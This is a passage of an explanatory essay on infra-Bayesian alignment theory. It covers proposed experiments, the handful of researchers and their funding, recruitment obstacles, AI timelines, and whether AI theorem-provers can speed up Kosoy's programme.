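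Another experiment could test whether networks learn partial descriptions of the world by training one to predict streams of bits. Every even bit would be 1 with a probability of 0.7, while the odd bits would follow some complicated pattern. After training, the odd bits would switch to a pattern the network had never seen. A network that had learned the rule for even bits separately would still give 1 a probability of 0.7 on those bits, and its average log loss on them would stay at about 0.88 bits. If its predictions for the even bits shifted to a probability of 0.5, the loss would rise to 1 bit. A stable loss would support Demski's suggestion that networks use partial models, but it wouldn't show that they assume the worst about everything else.

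A test for worst-case reasoning needs a choice on which the two theories disagree, such as the earlier one between action A, whose risk lies in a narrow range, and action B, whose risk could be much lower or much higher. If the experimenter spreads the risks evenly over their ranges during training and rewards good average results, the network should learn to pick B, as a Bayesian would. If an opponent sets the risks during training, the network should learn to pick A. Either result would mostly reflect the training, so the informative tests are new problems for which the training favoured neither answer.

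A language model might also pick A because people often avoid options with unknown odds and it has copied this habit from their writing. The experimenter could check by adding the second law from the earlier example, which makes an infra-Bayesian agent switch to B. A model that had only copied the habit might not switch.

The Napoleon objection could also be tested more directly. Researchers could record a trained agent's choices in several hundred such problems and use half of them to fit three models: a Bayesian one, an infra-Bayesian one and a simple list of habits. They would then compare how well each model predicted the other half. The test needs unseen choices because a credal set has more adjustable numbers than a single distribution and will usually fit old data better. If the infra-Bayesian model predicted no better than the list of habits, that would be some evidence for Matolcsi's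 doubts, at least for that kind of agent.

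## How few people work on it, and why

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that about three people work full-time on the learning-theoretic agenda, the wider programme that includes infra-Bayesianism. It names Kosoy, Appel and Gergely Szucs, who taught the 2025 online course. The reviewers weren't specialists and used only public information. They spent about two hours on each entry, and about one for the 2024 edition, so a change of one or two people between editions would be weak evidence of a real change.

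### From two researchers to about three

Matolcsi says that basically two people worked on the theory for its first few years. LessWrong's index of posts supports this: Kosoy and Appel wrote all the new mathematics it lists for 2020 and 2021, while other people wrote introductions or commentary.

More people began contributing in 2022, several through fellowships, but few stayed long. Matolcsi's fellowship lasted three and a half months, and he published four posts on the theory between February and April 2023. By 2025 he was writing about a different theoretical programme, the Alignment Research Center's attempt to explain mathematically how neural networks behave. Arb Research lists him as the only critic of that programme and the only critic of Kosoy's, so critics with the necessary mathematics seem to be as scarce as researchers.

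Others were also involved only briefly, at least in public. Viktoria Malyasova wrote one related post in 2022 and another in 2023. Hanna Gabor's only post in the index is the 2024 account of infra-Bayesian haggling. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, gave Paul Rapoport a grant for independent research on infra-Bayesian agents in population games. The index doesn't show whether any of these people kept working without publishing, or why any of them stopped. Szucs, who had worked with Kosoy for two years by January 2025, is the clearest example of someone who stayed.

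The estimate of three leaves out part-time and occasional contributors. Gelb and Ogren both published technical work in 2025, and Arb Research lists that work among the agenda's results but doesn't name either as staff. In 2026 Pathak wrote a paper with Kosoy, and Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built their agent. The theory has more contributors than in 2021, but most don't appear to work on it full-time.

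Kosoy's group also divides its time among three main research areas, and its own summary mentions infra-Bayesianism only in the area that deals with situations involving several agents. The other two are how learners can exploit regularities built out of simpler parts, and how agents can reason about their own thinking. Infra-Bayesianism itself may therefore get less than the equivalent of three people working full-time.

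### Who pays for the work

The group is called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, or CORAL. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Kosoy describes a team of two, Kosoy and Appel, and asks for money to hire a third researcher for about a year. The appeal raised nothing, and the site lists it as not funded.

CORAL had other money. Kosoy reports spending about $400,000 in the year before the appeal. It came from ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a donor lottery, in which one donor wins the right to direct everybody's contributions. Two of these sources paid Kosoy directly, not the group. Arb Research also lists the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Coefficient Giving, the large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, as funders.

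If the $400,000 covered only Kosoy and Appel, a third researcher would cost roughly another $200,000 a year. That is a small sum in AI research, and the failed appeal suggests that a lack of money has limited the group's size. But this was only one appeal on one site, and it drew no public comments, so it doesn't show that donors examined the plan and rejected it.

Kosoy didn't expect money to be enough. The appeal lists ways the project might fail. The first is not finding a suitable researcher, and the second is hiring one who turns out not to be skilled enough. Only the last concerns the research itself, which might go in an unsuccessful direction.

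There have been smaller efforts to bring in outsiders. ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) raises donations to support researchers in this field. Lorxus, who wrote the long 2023 rewrite, submitted work for an ALTER Prize in September 2023. The LessWrong index lists no other entry and no comments on this one.

### Why more people don't join

Training takes so long that a fellowship can end before a newcomer is ready to contribute, as Matolcsi's experience shows. CORAL's appeal lists training the new researcher as a separate goal, before writing papers together. In a team of two, the same people would do the training and prove the theorems, so a new recruit probably slows the research at first.

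Will Petillo, who interviewed Kosoy about the value of theoretical work, described a trade-off that makes this worse. Anyone can discuss whether machines have goals or understanding, but the vagueness that lets everyone take part also makes such questions impossible to settle. Kosoy's more precise versions might have answers, but only people who know a lot of mathematics can work on them.

The practical benefits are also a long way off, partly because of how Kosoy does research. In the 2022 AXRP interview, Kosoy described alternating between turning an informal problem into mathematics and solving the resulting mathematical problem. If the solution makes no sense for the original purpose, Kosoy changes the assumptions. Sometimes working through the mathematics leads Kosoy to a better way to think about the problem.

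Kosoy begins with the strongest simplifying assumptions that don't make the problem trivial. A problem is nontrivial if it requires proving something that doesn't follow immediately from the definitions. Once this simple version is solved, Kosoy removes the assumptions one at a time. Separate lines of research should eventually merge into a single theory of AI and alignment.

Starting with a deliberately oversimplified world is a sensible way to approach a hard problem, but a newcomer's first theorem will usually be about such a world, and its practical value depends on other people completing the later steps. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has a reason to choose work that could be useful sooner.

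Infra-Bayesianism also had few related projects to recruit from. When Filan asked which other people's research fitted well with it, Kosoy couldn't name a project that obviously did, but mentioned a recent post by Demski.

Meanwhile, a researcher who wants to work on existing AI systems has far more colleagues and employers to choose from. These are some of Arb Research's estimates:

| Research area | Full-time staff |
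|---|---|
| Improving trained models by adjusting their outputs | More than 500 |
| Finding and monitoring concepts inside models | 50–100 |
| Studying how structure forms during training | 10–50 |
| Proving that a safety process works given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Explaining network behaviour mathematically (Alignment Research Center) | 1–10 |
| Understanding how different minds form the same concepts | 1–10 |
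| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |

The first figure includes staff at most of the large AI companies, whose work also improves products, so it doesn't measure only interest in safety. The lower rows matter more for judging Kosoy's programme. Other theoretical programmes are nearly as small, so the difficulty of the infra-Bayesian posts can't be the main reason for the shortage. The shortage is probably mostly due to a general lack of people and jobs in alignment theory.

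AIXI Labs, a group that studies ideal agents of Hutter's type, has a similar complaint about its own field. It believes academia has largely abandoned algorithmic information theory, the study of the shortest programs that can reproduce given data. University departments that don't teach a subject produce few graduates who can work on it.

Even people who like learning theory have other options. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, is about how the training process affects what a model does in new situations. A mathematician can work on that question while studying systems that already exist. Kosoy says CORAL's work on regularities built from simpler parts might also help explain this.

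Secrecy probably has a smaller effect. Kosoy won't discuss practical implementations in public, which could discourage engineers who want to build something. But the definitions, theorems, lectures and exercises are public, so a mathematician has plenty to work on.

### Matolcsi's advice to mathematicians

Matolcsi chose Kosoy's programme because he was a pure mathematician and it seemed the closest match to his skills. He met other pure mathematicians who had become convinced that alignment mattered and then turned to infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical proposal available. In retrospect, he thought this was a poor way to choose a research topic.

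Matolcsi exempted Kosoy from the criticism. He believed Kosoy honestly considered this mathematics the best route to alignment and would have switched to programming or philosophy if either had seemed more important. A newcomer who picks the theory because it suits their skills lacks that conviction, and may leave once they stop enjoying the mathematics or start to doubt its use. This could help explain why so few trainees stayed, although only Matolcsi has publicly given his reasons in any detail.

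Matolcsi advised newcomers to start with the problems and leave the formalism for later. He suggested they read *Embedded Agency* and Kosoy's 2023 summary of the agenda, choose a problem that seems important, and try to build a theory of it. He admitted that most people who try this won't get far, but he saw a real chance that someone would find a framework that made progress easier and gave stronger results sooner. Those who fail can still turn to Kosoy's work.

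He gave this advice because he saw little evidence that infra-Bayesianism was especially promising, so choosing it meant preferring Kosoy's best guess to one's own. He believed Kosoy would agree that the evidence wasn't strong yet, and would be happy if someone found a better theory. He made a partial exception for people who care mainly about non-realizability, who might spend less time working alone because they could learn something useful from the theory.

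Matolcsi wrote this in February 2023, before the bandit thesis, the refereed 2025 paper and the efficient algorithm of 2026. Those results make the theory a better starting point for someone who wants to prove regret bounds. His advice holds up better for people working on traps, which infra-Bayesianism still doesn't solve, and for people who haven't yet decided which problem matters to them.

### How much time the work has

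The theory has progressed since 2020, but slowly. Kosoy had already spent about five years on alignment research when the first posts appeared. The regret bounds for infinitely many actions took another four years, and an efficient algorithm for a class of this kind took two more.

Another measure is how much of the follow-up work that Kosoy hoped to do in 2022 has appeared. Kosoy told AXRP about three projects. The first was an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every measurable quantity has a definite value and its usual probabilities, while the correlations between quantities are left to Knightian uncertainty. The LessWrong index lists a long article on this from February 2024. The second was a set of regret bounds for physicalist agents, and the third was a theorem showing that such agents in the same universe wouldn't disagree just because they see it from different places.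 The index lists no article devoted to either of the last two by the end of 2025.

Wyeth had doubts in 2025 about completing a theory of agents, partly because this pace might not be fast enough. Demski's list of priorities had started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake people within a few years. Wyeth pointed out that anyone who took the scenario seriously had about two years to develop a safer technology.

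Kosoy thought that no method was likely to make a noticeable difference to the risk within two years, but that more than 15 years more likely than not remained. Together, these beliefs support slow theoretical work, because if nothing is likely to help in the short scenario, researchers may as well prepare for the long one.

Forecasts made in 2026 allow for both scenarios. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The July 2026 estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives an expert median of 2050, using a very demanding definition of general AI and assuming that it arrives this century.

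Kosoy's 15 years would end in 2040. If the Metaculus date is right, infra-Bayesian researchers have about six years left, roughly as long as they have already had, and at the same pace they would be unlikely to finish a theory of agents in that time. The 2050 date would give them 24 years. A funder who sees a 20 per cent chance of having 15 years should value work that needs all of that time a third as much as a funder who sees a 60 per cent chance. Intermediate results that are useful sooner would narrow the difference.

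### Whether AI can do some of the work

AI systems that prove theorems might let a small group move faster. In an online dispute from the GPT-4 period, a sceptic argued that a specialised AI could speed up infra-Bayesianism only as much as random mathematicians could, by proving theorems and solving well-defined problems. The sceptic thought that such an AI couldn't contribute to the hardest thinking because it wouldn't understand the purpose of the research, and that an AI able to do that thinking would be clever enough to be dangerous.

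The sceptic claimed that making a safe system would take at least as many hours of difficult human thought as the system could save over the next 20 years or so. An opponent called this absurdly overconfident and replied that checking work is often much easier than producing it, so a few people could supervise a large amount of automated research. The opponent also thought developers could keep the danger very low by testing and monitoring such systems and using them only internally.

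AI has become much better at mathematics since then, and GPT-6 Astra has now improved a result in infra-Bayesianism itself, Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and the size of the problem, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000. This is a substantial contribution to a central question of the theory, though Kosoy and Pathak had already chosen the question and proved a weaker answer. The sceptic described this kind of help as something an AI could provide, but it is worth more than the sceptic implied.

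The broader evidence is impressive but partly unverified. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it hasn't made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had very little time to examine them.

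AI has done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and both involved experiments rather than pure mathematics, but they suggest that AI systems are better at carrying out a well-defined task than at judging what counts as a good answer.

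Kosoy's work consists of deciding what to prove and proving it. An AI that made proofs ten times faster would make the research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast if proofs take half of a researcher's time, and about five times as fast if they take nine-tenths. Kosoy hasn't published how the time is divided, so nobody outside the group knows which figure is closer. Faster proofs can also help with deciding what to prove, by showing sooner that a definition was wrong.

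AI could help with checking, too. If someone translated the 2020 posts into Lean, a computer could verify the proofs that almost no outsider has worked through. People would still have to check that the formal definitions meant what Kosoy and Appel intended, but this would take far less time than checking every step by hand. Checking proofs in Lean would also make AI-written ones safer to use, because nobody would have to trust the model that wrote them.

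A mathematician who follows Matolcsi's advice and tries to build a rival theory could use the same tools as easily as CORAL can, and AI companies already use them to develop more capable systems. Faster proofs will therefore help infra-Bayesianism most if the tools speed up its development more than they shorten the time left to finish it.
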